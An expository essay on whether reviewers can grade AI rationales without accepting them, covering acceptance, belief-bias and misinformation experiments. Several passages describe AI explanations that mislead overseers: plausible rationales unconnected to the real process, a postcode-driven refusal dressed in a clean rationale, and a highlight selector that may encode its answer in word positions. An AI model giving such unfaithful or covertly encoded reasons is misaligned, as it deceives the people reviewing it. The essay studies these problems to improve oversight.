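# Whether human reviewers can evaluate AI rationales without accepting their content

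## What does it mean to evaluate a rationale without accepting it?

Many AI systems give reasons for their answers. A chatbot may explain its answer to a medical question, a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative may highlight the words that counted most, and a reasoning model writes a long reasoning trace before its final answer. A rationale is the set of reasons an AI system states for an answer, in whatever form a person sees them. Annotators rate rationales so that developers can train better models, fact-checkers compare them with sources, clinicians read them before acting on a suggested diagnosis, and overseers search them for signs that a system has gone wrong. Most of these reviewers have opinions about the subject, and often about the answer, before they start. Whether they can judge how good a rationale is without accepting its content is partly a psychological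 question, but it also depends on what "good" means, and in this setting it means at least five things.

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to sort household claims. A family reports a flooded ground floor, and the system recommends refusing the claim. Its rationale has two premises, that the policy excludes river flooding and that the water came from a river. A claims handler reviewing this recommendation can ask five different questions.

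| What she judges | Her question | Where she would look |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Should the insurer refuse this claim? | The whole file, including matters the rationale leaves out |
| Premises | Does the policy exclude river flooding, and did the water come from a river? | The policy wording, a surveyor's report, river levels for that week |
| Support | If both premises were true, how strongly would they favour refusal? | The rationale, with some knowledge of how such policies work |
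| Clarity | Can a reader tell what the premises are and how they bear on refusal? | The text |
| Faithfulness | Did the system reach its recommendation by way of the exclusion and the river? | Tests on the system |

The answers can differ. If the policy lapsed a month before the flood and the water came from a burst main, refusal is right, but the system reached that conclusion from a false premise. If the water came from the hoses of a fire crew that was pumping from the river to save the building next door, both premises are true but support refusal only weakly, because no river flooded and the exclusion probably does not apply. The two sentences would be just as clear if both were false. And even a true and well-argued rationale gives a wrong account of the process if the system recommended refusal because the family lives in a postcode with many refused claims.

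Some combinations of judgments are still inconsistent. If the handler thinks the premises would settle the matter against paying, but she is sure that the insurer should pay, then she must reject at least one premise to be consistent, though she need not know which. She can judge how much the river would matter without having any view about the river, which makes support the natural candidate for evaluation without acceptance. Clarity is another candidate, though a less interesting one. A reviewer cannot evaluate a premise as true without accepting it, because judging it true means believing it, but she can check the premise while doubting the conclusion.

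### Faithfulness and plausibility

The handler cannot learn whether the two sentences are faithful by reading them more closely. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about systems that process language, separates two properties that researchers had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing a rationale seems to a reader. Faithfulness is how accurately it represents the process that produced the answer. A rationale can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then composes reasons for another model's decisions. Its training rewards text that resembles human explanation, and nothing ties that text to the other model's actual process. They worry most about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds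 the attached explanation plausible, and wrongly takes it for the model's reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg also claim that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation, and that human ratings therefore measure plausibility. This argument goes slightly too far, since partial understanding is common and reviewers can run tests. The handler could change "river" to "burst pipe" in the file and see whether the recommendation changes. The paper describes similar tests, in which researchers erase the words that an explanation marks as important and check whether the model's decision changes. Still, the argument does establish that evidence of faithfulness has to come from the system's behaviour, because a convincing text can accompany any process.

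Better decisions by a system's users do not show that its explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make fewer mistakes, although the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system worked. They also reject the demand for perfect faithfulness. Because an explanation is an approximation and loses information, they want researchers to ask how faithful it is, and for which inputs.

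Even a faithful rationale can mislead its reader. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) examined two-part systems in which a selector picks words from a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers commonly call such highlights faithful, because the predictor saw nothing else. But a selector could encode its own classification in the pattern of the highlights, for example by marking words near the start for one answer and near the end for another. To test for this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to predict each system's decision from the positions of the highlighted words alone. On a set of film reviews, where chance was 50 per cent, it was right 69 per cent of the time for one system and 54 per cent for another. They note that this does not prove that the predictors used the pattern.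 But nothing ruled it out, and a reader who saw ordinary words highlighted would not suspect it.

The same paper argues that highlights should not be called "rationales", because the word suggests human intent behind the selection. A reviewer can use the word without implying such intent. Whether an AI system asserts its reasons, or is committed to them in any sense, is a separate dispute.

### Believing, accepting, supposing and suspending judgment

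To explain "without accepting it," we can start with belief, the attitude of taking something to be true. Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* sets out the standard philosophical picture, on which beliefs form more or less automatically in response to evidence, and people cannot choose them for moral or practical reasons. People also keep their beliefs from one setting to another. In Soter's example, it would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays that Mercury is the planet closest to the sun.

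In philosophy, acceptance is more voluntary than belief. L. Jonathan Cohen wrote about this contrast in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). He defines accepting that p as having or adopting "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p" (quoted in Frankish 2004, *The premising machine*), which means including p among one's premises for deciding what to do or think in a particular context. A lawyer can accept her client's innocence during a trial while believing him guilty. Cohen asked whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept, and the same question applies to the handler's signature on a refusal.

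Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, added that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief uses his example of a person about to climb a ladder. She may already believe that the ladder is stable, but she does not accept that it is until she has checked, because a fall would be serious. The handler could likewise be privately convinced about the river but unwilling to sign before the surveyor reports. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen described the reverse case, in which a scientist builds on a theory without believing that it is literally true.

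It makes no difference to the family with the wet floor whether the handler believes the rationale or merely treats it as settled, because the insurer refuses the claim either way. So when judging reviews, it makes sense to count both believing what the rationale states and acting as if it were true as acceptance.

Supposition commits a person to much less than acceptance does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) describes supposing that P as forming a hypothetical representation of P, typically to reason through its consequences. People can do this at will. They can suppose that a candidate they detest wins an election and work out what would happen to the economy. Bratman insisted that accepting something in a context is more than supposing it. The handler who accepts that the water came from a river refuses the claim, whereas one who only supposes it works out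 what would follow and then drops the supposition.

The distinction between supposing and believing is sound, but it leaves open how well people keep the two separate. In the related case of imagining, the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler uses the term "quarantine" for keeping what is imagined from affecting what a person believes or does. For example, children who spill pretend tea do not expect a wet table. Quarantine sometimes fails, as when a person who has imagined a monster in the closet hesitates to open the door.

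Suspending judgment is different again. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, argued that it takes more than the absence of belief. Cavemen had no beliefs about the Large Hadron Collider, but they had not suspended judgment about what it would find. Having thought about the question is not enough either. In one of Friedman's examples, a man starts to consider whether Friedman's mother once sat on the jury in a bank robbery trial, but then the plumber arrives and he forgets the matter. He has no belief either way, yet he has not suspended judgment. Friedman concludes that suspension is an attitude in its own right, for which she borrows the phrase "committed neutrality", though she allows that a person who suspends may still lean to one side. Flamini (2024) treats suspension as suspended acceptance and argues, against the common view, that it is compatible with belief. On that account,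 a handler could keep her opinion about the river and still hold the question open for the purposes of the file.

To evaluate support, a reviewer needs to suppose the premises but does not need to suspend judgment about them. A handler who is certain that a pipe burst can still say how strong the case for refusal would be if a river had flooded. Telling reviewers to keep an open mind therefore asks more than this task requires, which is that they keep their own beliefs out of the grade. Soter's account of acceptance suggests how a mind might do something like this. She describes acceptance as a gate that leaves a belief in place but lets the person prevent it from having its usual effects on reasoning and action. As evidence that people have this ability, she cites research on emotion regulation, where people modulate their responses to what they feel. This evidence is by analogy, so it makes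 the ability plausible but does not show that reviewers can keep their beliefs out of their grades.

### Does calling an explanation good imply that it is true?

According to one objection, a reviewer who praises a rationale as a good explanation, or as giving good reasons, has already endorsed its content. If that is right, neutral praise is impossible, and no experiment is needed to show it. If the handler says that the river explains the wet floor, she is committed to the claim that the river flooded. If it turns out that a pipe burst, she has to take the remark back, because a flood that never happened explains nothing. "Good reason" works in much the same way. If the river didn't flood, the insurer only appeared to have a good reason to refuse on that ground.

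The philosopher of science Carl Hempel distinguished actual explanations from potential ones, which meet every condition on an explanation except possibly truth. A river flood would account for the silt on the carpet, the brown line along the wall and the timing after three days of rain, whether or not there was a flood. A burst pipe would account for the water but not the silt. The handler can rank the two by what each would explain before anyone has established what happened.

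Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, similarly distinguishes judging whether a result supports a hypothesis, disconfirms it or has no bearing on it from judging whether scientists ought to accept the hypothesis on all the evidence. He also calls a hypothesis "likely" to the extent that it is probable, and "lovely" to the extent that it would, if true, provide understanding. For example, the hypothesis that a neighbour diverted the river out of spite would explain a good deal about the flood but is very unlikely, while the hypothesis that water got in somehow is nearly certain but explains almost nothing.

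So the objection correctly describes one use of the words but is wrong about the task. A reviewer can say "This would be a good reason if it were true" without endorsing any claim about the river. The objection does show that wording matters. If a form includes the question "Does the rationale explain the recommendation?", a reviewer could read it as asking whether the premises would justify a refusal if true, whether they do justify one, or whether they led the system to recommend one. The third question is about faithfulness. If the reviewer only ticks "yes", we can't tell which question she answered.

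Lipton's own theory raises a further difficulty. He separated loveliness from likeliness in order to relate them. He holds that the lovelier explanation tends to be the likelier one, and that people judge how probable a hypothesis is by how good an explanation it would provide. If he is right about how people reason, a reviewer who notices how much a rationale would explain will tend to find it more believable for that reason. Whether she should is contested. Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, treats the search for explanations as a goal of its own in science, and on his account evidence that an explanation is true has to come from something other than its explanatory power. His caution seems especially apt for text from a generator trained to imitate good explanations, since it can produce lovely hypotheses whether or not they are true.

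### Where the separation stops

Loveliness and support both concern what would follow if the premises were true, but most people who ask whether an argument is good want to know more than that. Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, who helped found informal logic (the study of arguments in everyday language) in the 1970s, proposed that a good argument has premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient for it.

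Support, as the term has been used so far, consists of relevance and sufficiency. The handler can judge both by supposing that the premises are true. The river is relevant because the policy excludes river flooding, while the colour of the front door is irrelevant. It is harder to judge whether the two premises are sufficient, because water can come from a river without being river flooding, as the fire-crew case shows, and because the family may have bought extra cover that cancels the exclusion.

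To judge a premise's acceptability, a handler must decide whether it deserves acceptance in its own right. She can't do this just by supposing that the water came from a river; she has to look at the surveyor's report. An acceptable premise can still turn out to be false, so she may grant that the file supports the river premise while privately doubting it. That gives her some distance from the premise, but she isn't neutral, because she has taken a position on how well the evidence supports it.

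If a reviewer gives the argument full marks on all three criteria, she has little room to reject its conclusion. She could still reject it by citing information outside the argument, such as a letter in which the insurer promised to pay, because premises that ordinarily suffice for a decision may no longer suffice given new information. Without such information, it would be incoherent to rate the argument as good on all three criteria and refuse its conclusion. A reviewer can therefore evaluate how well the premises support the conclusion without accepting the argument, but she loses that ability as the question widens to whether the argument is good all things considered.

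*Reasons* (2002), a conference paper on argumentation, points out that judging an argument good requires deciding whether its grounds are sufficient for the context, and that the strength required depends on the purposes of the reasoning. Two handlers might agree about how far the premises favour refusal but disagree about whether they suffice, because one is deciding whether to send out a surveyor and the other whether to leave a family without money for repairs. A study would be mistaken to treat this disagreement about stakes as a difference in skill at judging arguments.

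### A test with four cells

To find out whether a reviewer has kept her opinion of the conclusion out of her judgment of support, an experimenter has to cross good and bad arguments with conclusions that the reviewer agrees with and conclusions that she rejects. Ratings of a single rationale are not enough, because a handler who thinks the insurer should refuse and rates the case for refusal highly may have read it well or may simply have liked its conclusion. For this handler, the four combinations might look like this.

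| | Conclusion she agrees with: refuse | Conclusion she rejects: pay |
|---|---|---|
| Good argument | The policy excludes river flooding. The river rose over its bank and into the house. | The policy covers burst pipes. A pipe burst and flooded the house. |
| Bad argument | The policy excludes river flooding. The house stands near a river. | The policy covers burst pipes. The house has old pipes. |

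If she judges only support, her ratings will differ between the rows but not between the columns. The agreement effect is a difference between the columns when the arguments are equally good. The tendency behind it, which psychologists call belief bias, is to judge an argument better when one finds its conclusion believable. Most reviewers could well show both differences, in which case the size of each matters.

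The instructions must tell the handler to take the premises as given. If the experimenter had asked her how good the arguments were all things considered, she could defend some difference between the columns, because a person who rejects a conclusion often has grounds to doubt a premise as well. Someone other than the reviewer must also decide which arguments count as good.

Two numbers from signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, make the results more exact. Let a hit be a good argument that the reviewer approves, and a false alarm a bad argument that she approves. Write z(p) for the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 0.99 and z(0.16) is about −0.99. Then:

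d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

The first formula measures sensitivity, which is how well the reviewer tells good arguments from bad ones, apart from her general readiness to say yes. A d' of zero means she approves bad arguments as often as good ones. The second formula measures response bias, which is that general readiness. A negative c means she leans towards yes, and a positive c means she leans towards no.

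Suppose the handler approves 84 per cent of the good arguments for refusal and 50 per cent of the bad ones. Her d' is 0.99 − 0 = 0.99, and her c is −(0.99 + 0)/2, or about −0.50. Among arguments for paying, she approves 50 per cent of the good ones and 16 per cent of the bad ones. Her d' is still 0 − (−0.99) = 0.99, but her c is about +0.50. She distinguishes good arguments from bad equally well on both sides, and her agreement with a conclusion changes only how readily she approves arguments for it.

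A colleague has the same figures as the handler for refusal, but he approves 84 per cent of the good arguments for paying and 16 per cent of the bad. His d' is 0.99 for refusal, where he agrees with the conclusion, and 1.99 for paying, where he does not. He reads less critically when he likes the conclusion, and so lets more bad arguments through. An employer could correct for the handler's leaning by comparing her approvals within each side, but no rescaling of the colleague's approvals will recover the distinctions he failed to make.

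Both formulas assume that the reviewer's impressions of good and of bad arguments follow normal curves of equal spread. If they don't, a change in the reviewer's readiness to say yes can look like a change in sensitivity. Both formulas also require an answer key, which depends on what the reviewer is judging. For judgments of support, an experimenter can write arguments with known flaws, as in the table. For judgments about the truth of premises, the policy and the surveyor's report can often provide the key. For judgments of faithfulness, the key has to come from tests on the AI system, and readers' ratings alone don't show which approvals were hits.

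## Can people understand a claim without coming to believe it?

To judge how strongly a river flood would support refusing the claim, the handler has to think about a flood without coming to believe that one happened. According to one theory in psychology, people can't do this, at least not at first, because understanding a sentence already includes believing it, though most people would assume they can. Psychologists have tested the theory by checking what people believe, or remember as true, after reading short statements. The results are therefore direct evidence about how reviewers judge the truth of premises and conclusions, but only indirect evidence about how they judge support.

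### Two models of belief

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, traced the dispute to two seventeenth-century philosophers. On the view they attribute to René Descartes, a person first represents an idea without marking it as true or false, then assesses it and accepts or rejects it on that basis. On the view they attribute to Baruch Spinoza, a person accepts an idea in the act of representing it. They may assess it afterwards, but if it turns out to be false, they have to do extra work to "unaccept" it.

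They compare the mind to a library that holds few novels. A Cartesian librarian reads every new book and puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on nonfiction, so an untagged book is one he hasn't read. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction. This saves him much work, but a new novel looks exactly like nonfiction until he tags it.

The two models give the same result for a reader who has time to finish checking, but they differ for one who is hurried or distracted. Suppose the handler answers the phone while checking a rationale that contains some false statements. If Descartes was right, the interruption should leave her undecided about true and false statements alike. If Spinoza was right, it should leave her believing the false statements, without affecting her judgment of the true ones.

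### The interruption experiments

In the first of their three studies, Gilbert and colleagues told 35 students that they would be learning words of the Hopi language. The students saw statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds each. Words like "twyrin" were invented, so nobody could draw on prior knowledge. After a pause, the word "true" or "false" usually appeared. On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. They were later tested on whether each statement was true, false, seen without a label, or never seen.

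The tone did not impair memory for true statements, which students identified correctly 55 per cent of the time without it and 58 per cent with it. For false statements, correct identification fell from 55 per cent without the tone to 35 per cent with it, and the share that students called true rose from 21 to 33 per cent. The Spinozan model predicts this asymmetry, but the evidence is thin because each student saw only two false statements interrupted by the tone, and the rise from 21 to 33 per cent just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

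In the second study, twenty women watched videos of smiling men and learned from a label whether each man's happiness was real or faked. They correctly identified 65 per cent of fake smiles when undisturbed but only 35 per cent when a tone distracted them, while for genuine smiles the rate went from 60 to 65 per cent. Whether the label came before or after the face made no detectable difference. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people cannot protect themselves by adopting a sceptical attitude in advance. If so, warning reviewers that a system is unreliable would do little for those who are distracted. But each woman saw only one interrupted face for each combination of label and timing, so the study could easily have missed a benefit of seeing the label first.

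The third study is closest to a reviewer's situation when skimming. Thirty students memorised facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then had to either speed-read each sentence they saw or judge whether it was true. Nobody interrupted them. They correctly judged 83.1 per cent of false sentences they had not seen before, but 75.5 per cent of those they had speed-read about ten seconds earlier. For true sentences, speed-reading raised accuracy from 91.6 to 95.9 per cent.

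If "true" counts as a yes, these averages give a d' of about 2.3 without speed-reading and 2.4 with it, while c falls from about −0.2 to −0.5. So speed-reading made students more inclined to say "true" but hardly changed how well they told true sentences from false ones.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, moved from testing recall to testing decisions. Participants read crime reports that mixed true and false statements, then recommended a prison sentence or said how much they liked the person described. Marsh and Yang (2017) describe participants as playing the role of judge in robbery cases, knowing that true statements were in black and false ones in red. In one report, the false statements made the crime worse, for example by giving the robber a gun. Some participants had to do a second task while reading or, in the last of the three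 experiments, had limited time.

The essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* reports that distracted participants recommended a sentence of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the robber and nearly twice that when they made the crime sound worse. Undistracted participants recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years, respectively. The false statements affected the distracted participants' recommendations even though red ink marked the statements as ones to ignore.

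### When the reader knows something

A person who learns that a Hopi statement such as "a twyrin is a doctor" is false has learned almost nothing, because a twyrin could still be anything else. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that this made it hard to remember that the statement was false. By contrast, a reader who learns that George does not own a television can remember instead that George is unusual.

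"Believe It or Not: On the Possibility of Suspending Belief" (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) reports an experiment in which twenty students saw faces with statements about the person, labelled true or false, and a tone interrupted some trials. When a statement was uninformative if false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast", interruption damaged memory for falsity more than memory for truth, as Gilbert and colleagues had found in 1993. When a statement was informative if false, interruption did no more damage to memory for falsity than to memory for truth. The paper also points out that the 1993 study deliberately used statements that could not simply be negated to yield a true one.

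Their other experiment tested suspension more directly, without a memory test. Sixteen students read a statement such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best" and then decided as fast as possible whether a string of letters was a word. People recognise a word faster when something has just brought its meaning to mind. Students recognised related words such as "optimist" in an average of 626 milliseconds after a statement labelled true, 721 after one labelled false, and 698 when they did not yet know whether the statement was true. If they had believed the unlabelled statements, they should have responded about as fast as they did after statements labelled true. But recognition speed is an indirect sign of belief, and each statement had been on the screen for four seconds, so students could have briefly believed it at first and then stopped.

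Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don’t have to believe everything you read*, objected that nobody has beliefs about twyrins or glarks, whereas people usually check what they read against what they know. They repeated the Hopi procedure with 36 students and real-world statements. People have firm views about some of these, such as "Soft soap is edible", but few have firm views about others, such as "Tooth paste contains sulfur". Distraction lowered correct answers from 55 to 45 per cent for false statements about which few people have firm views, but only from 83 to 79 per cent for false statements that conflicted with firm knowledge. The the smaller drop fell a little short of statistical significance. Firm knowledge therefore protected distracted readers well against accepting false statements, though perhaps not completely.

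Richter and colleagues argue that readers check plausibility as part of understanding, with little effort and without intending to. They do not conclude that Descartes was right. In one of their experiments, participants only had to judge whether words were spelled correctly, but they had more difficulty saying "yes" to a correctly spelled word when it belonged to a false sentence. A reader who rejects a claim this quickly has not come to believe it, but she hasn't suspended judgment either. A handler who knows that a pipe burst will reject the river premise as she reads it, and must then set that rejection aside to judge support. If knowledge interferes even with judging spelling, it could well interfere with judging support.

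### Belief or guesswork?

The smiling-face results allow a simpler explanation than automatic belief. With the tone, participants correctly identified 65 per cent of genuine smiles and 35 per cent of fake ones, so they called about 65 per cent of both kinds genuine and could no longer tell them apart. Participants who had lost track of the labels and guessed "genuine" about two times in three would produce these figures without having believed anything.

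Gilbert and colleagues considered whether guessing could explain the results of their Hopi study. They argued against it because students who wrongly claimed to have seen a new statement called it false more often than true, and because students did not hesitate longer over interrupted statements. These findings count somewhat against guessing, but they don't cover the experiment with faces. In *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, Street and Kingstone (2016) let distracted people answer that they were unsure, and the bias towards believing disappeared. On their "informed Cartesian" account, people under load are undecided, and when an experimenter makes them choose, they guess from whatever the context suggests. The Hopi test did offer the answer "no information", but this meant that no label had appeared, so a student who had seen a label and forgotten it had no accurate answer to give.

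People guessing whether a statement is true can go by how plausible it sounds. In *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment in a preregistered study, using statements of high and low plausibility. They found no bias towards "true" for implausible statements, and they suggest that readers initially represent such statements as false. If understanding always came with belief, plausibility should have made no difference at that initial stage.

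The most recent replication suggests that the difference arises later. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, showed 328 people statements such as "In France, you can marry a dead person", followed by "true", "false" or a question mark. They did not test the effect of interruption, because they used no distracting task. Like Vorms and colleagues, they found that people identified plausible statements correctly more often when the label was "true". The pattern was not significant on their preregistered measure, which counts only statements that participants recognised.

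The researchers then used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. When people recognised a statement but had forgotten its label, and guessed either "true" or "false", they guessed "true" 54 per cent of the time for plausible statements and 29 per cent for implausible ones. By contrast, people remembered the labels of implausible statements better when the label was the surprising one, "true", than when it was "false".

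This weakens the original argument for the Spinozan model, because a late guess can be mistaken for an early belief. It also weakens the conclusion that readers represent implausible statements as false from the start, since a late guess would explain those errors too. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2019), whom Ford and Nadarevic cite, found that distraction also impairs memory for the label "true". This is another problem for the Spinozan model, because that label should need no extra processing if truth is the default.

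### Mandelbaum's defence

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum has defended the Spinozan view since 2014, partly with co-authors. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* argues that people who take in a claim under cognitive load go on to use it as a premise in further inferences, which is how beliefs function. The prison sentences fit this account better than the theory that participants were guessing, because nobody asked them to guess whether the robber had a gun before they chose a sentence. Current defenders also allow the automatic belief to be unconscious, in which case a reader's feeling that she is keeping an open mind is no evidence that she is.

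A defender of the theory can answer the experiments on knowledge by saying that readers believed "Soft soap is edible" for an instant and rejected it before the tone could interfere. None of the methods described here could easily detect such a brief belief. But this reply makes the theory much less important for reviewers, because a belief that lasts less than a second cannot affect a grade given minutes later unless its effects outlast it.

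Reading a false claim can still affect a person's judgment. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, found that repetition makes even highly implausible statements seem truer. Salovich (2022), in *Evaluative Mindsets and the Influence of False Information*, describes a large body of research in which people's later judgments shifted after reading obviously false statements. Familiarity could produce these effects even if people can understand a claim without believing it, but a reviewer who reads the same false premise in forty rationales is exposed to them either way.

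### What suspension costs a reviewer

Participants in these experiments read single sentences or short reports and then said what was true, or acted on it, but they didn't judge arguments. A distracted reader could wrongly remember that the robber had a gun and still judge correctly that a gun would justify a longer sentence. The results therefore don't show whether people can judge fairly how well a premise supports a conclusion. They do point to one way a review can go wrong, which is that the reviewer starts treating a premise as established when she has only read it.

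Within those limits, the evidence favours the view that people with time or relevant knowledge can understand a claim without believing it for more than an instant. The risk of believing a claim just from reading it is greatest when a hurried reader meets plausible statements on an unfamiliar subject. Many AI rationales are read under these conditions. Reviewers also have to work out for themselves which statements are false, whereas participants in the experiments learned this from a label.

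In the glark study, students needed 1.3 seconds to speed-read a sentence and 1.9 seconds to judge it. For a reasoning trace of 200 such sentences, the difference adds up to just under two minutes. That is a minimum, because the students had memorised the relevant facts shortly before, whereas the handler would have to open the surveyor's report. Judging also takes attention, and how much depends on what the reader knows. A single button press at the wrong moment lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on false statements about invented words, 10 on unfamiliar facts, and 4 on falsehoods that readers could recognise for themselves.

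## Do people judge an argument by its quality or by whether they agree?

To grade support fairly, the handler has to avoid believing the premises as she reads them. She also has to keep her opinion about paying the claim from affecting the grade. Psychologists have studied how well people do this since at least the 1920s, mostly with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about three categories of things. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever both premises are true. Validity is the strongest support that premises can give, and logic determines whether a syllogism is valid, regardless of anyone's opinion. Studies of everyday arguments are closer to a reviewer's work but harder to interpret, because there is no equivalent standard for grading those arguments.

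### Cigarettes and police dogs

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, set the pattern for later work. They tested 120 students in three experiments, and most of the students read short passages in the style of current affairs articles. One passage included the statements that no highly trained dogs are vicious and that some police dogs are vicious. The students had to say whether it followed that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. This conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the passage. The researchers told the students to take their time, assume everything in the passage was true, and answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

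Each student saw valid and invalid arguments, some with believable conclusions and some with unbelievable ones. The table shows the four combinations for the passage about smoking. The percentages are the share of each kind that students accepted, averaged over all topics and all three experiments.

| | Believable: "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" | Unbelievable: "Some cigarettes are not addictive" |
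|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. **89%** | No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. **56%** |
| Invalid | No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. **71%** | No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. **10%** |

Most people wrongly accept the invalid argument with the believable conclusion. Its premises could both be true if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, but its conclusion would then be false. Students accepted arguments like this 71 per cent of the time, probably because the conclusion is true in the actual world.

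Students still accepted valid arguments 32 percentage points more often than invalid ones, averaged across believable and unbelievable conclusions. But they accepted believable conclusions 47 points more often than unbelievable ones. A reviewer who judged only whether the premises supported the conclusion would accept believable and unbelievable conclusions equally often.

Other researchers had suggested that such errors come from misreading the premises, for example by taking "all A are B" to mean that all B are A. Evans and colleagues therefore used only premises that people can safely reverse, such as "no A are B". In their second experiment, one group saw the premises without the surrounding passage, and its results were much the same. In the third, the instructions told students to accept a conclusion "if, and only if" it logically followed, and repeated the point at the end. Students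 still accepted 67 per cent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. *Debiasing by instruction* reports another experiment in which belief bias persisted despite instructions that stressed logical necessity, although Newstead and colleagues had reported a different result in 1992. Reviewers need to be told clearly what to judge, but these results give little reason to think that is enough.

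False premises are a confound that is hard to remove, because any valid argument with a false conclusion has at least one. A student who rejected "Some cigarettes are not addictive" might therefore have been reacting to an odd premise. Evans and colleagues thought this was a minor factor, because most of the 48 students who reasoned aloud had not started from the premises.

When students mentioned only the conclusion, they wrongly rejected 70 per cent of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. The error rate was 48 per cent when they started with the conclusion and then went on to the premises, and 30 per cent when they worked from the premises to the conclusion. Students who started from the premises also made fewer errors on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but still accepted 54 per cent of them. Nobody assigned the students an order, so the difference may partly reflect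 how hard they were trying.

When students explained their answers, those who had rejected a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion cited irrelevant information 63 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for those who had accepted it. Evans and colleagues concluded that some of these explanations were rationalisations, which students gave to defend answers they had already chosen based on belief. A reviewer's written reasons for a grade can therefore be unfaithful in the same sense as an AI system's.

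### Worse reasoning, or a lower bar?

People accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, by 46 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable and by 18 when it was believable. For decades, most researchers took this as evidence that people reason less well when a conclusion is believable. One theory, selective scrutiny, was that people accept arguments with believable conclusions without checking them. Another, misinterpreted necessity, was that people fall back on their beliefs when the premises allow a conclusion but don't guarantee it. Evans and colleagues had considered both explanations but doubted selective scrutiny, because students reasoning aloud were only slightly more likely to ignore the premises when the conclusion was believable.

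Both theories are meant to explain a difference in percentage points, which is a poor measure of how well reviewers distinguish good arguments from bad. Suppose a reviewer has a d' of 1, the measure of sensitivity introduced earlier. If she has no bias toward approving or rejecting, she approves about 69 per cent of good arguments and 31 per cent of bad ones, a gap of 38 points. If she becomes so lenient that she approves 84 per cent of bad arguments, she will approve about 98 per cent of good ones. The gap shrinks to 14 points, though she distinguishes good arguments from bad as well as before.

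*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes how this problem divided researchers. Klauer and colleagues criticised the usual analysis in 2000, but their own model still indicated that believable conclusions impaired people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that belief changes only how readily people say "valid", which would mean that most theories of belief bias had been explaining an effect that didn't exist.

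Dube and colleagues asked people to rate how sure they were that an argument was valid or invalid, on a six-point scale from "very sure invalid" to "very sure valid". Researchers can draw the line between yes and no at several places on such a scale. Counting only "very sure valid" as a yes gives low rates of hits (valid arguments accepted) and false alarms (invalid arguments accepted), and counting more of the scale as a yes raises both. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate gives a curve, which is higher when people are better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. If belief damaged reasoning, believable conclusions should have produced a lower curve than unbelievable ones, but the points for both fell on a single curve.

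The averages from 1983 seem to contradict this. For believable conclusions, d' is about 0.7 and c about −0.9; for unbelievable ones, d' is about 1.4 and c about +0.6. So by these formulas, students were more lenient and less discriminating when they found the conclusion believable. However, the formulas assume that valid and invalid arguments vary equally in how strong they seem. If valid arguments vary more, d' comes out too low for lenient judges and too high for strict ones, which would produce this pattern even if discrimination had not changed.

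Dube and colleagues found signs of such unequal spread, but they pooled answers from different people and different problems, which can distort the curves. Trippas and colleagues therefore reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, using a model that allowed for differences between people, problems and studies. They found no systematic inequality in spread, so d' is usable after all. They also found that believability did not generally affect how well people distinguished valid from invalid arguments, and a new experiment with a different task supported this conclusion. The 1983 averages are weak evidence against it because they pool people and problems in the way Trippas and colleagues warn about.

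This is fairly good news for anyone who organises reviews, because it suggests that the typical reviewer resembles the handler in the four-cell example, whose leaning an employer could correct for. Consistent with this, *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) found no sign of belief bias in two experiments where people had to choose the valid one of two syllogisms shown together.

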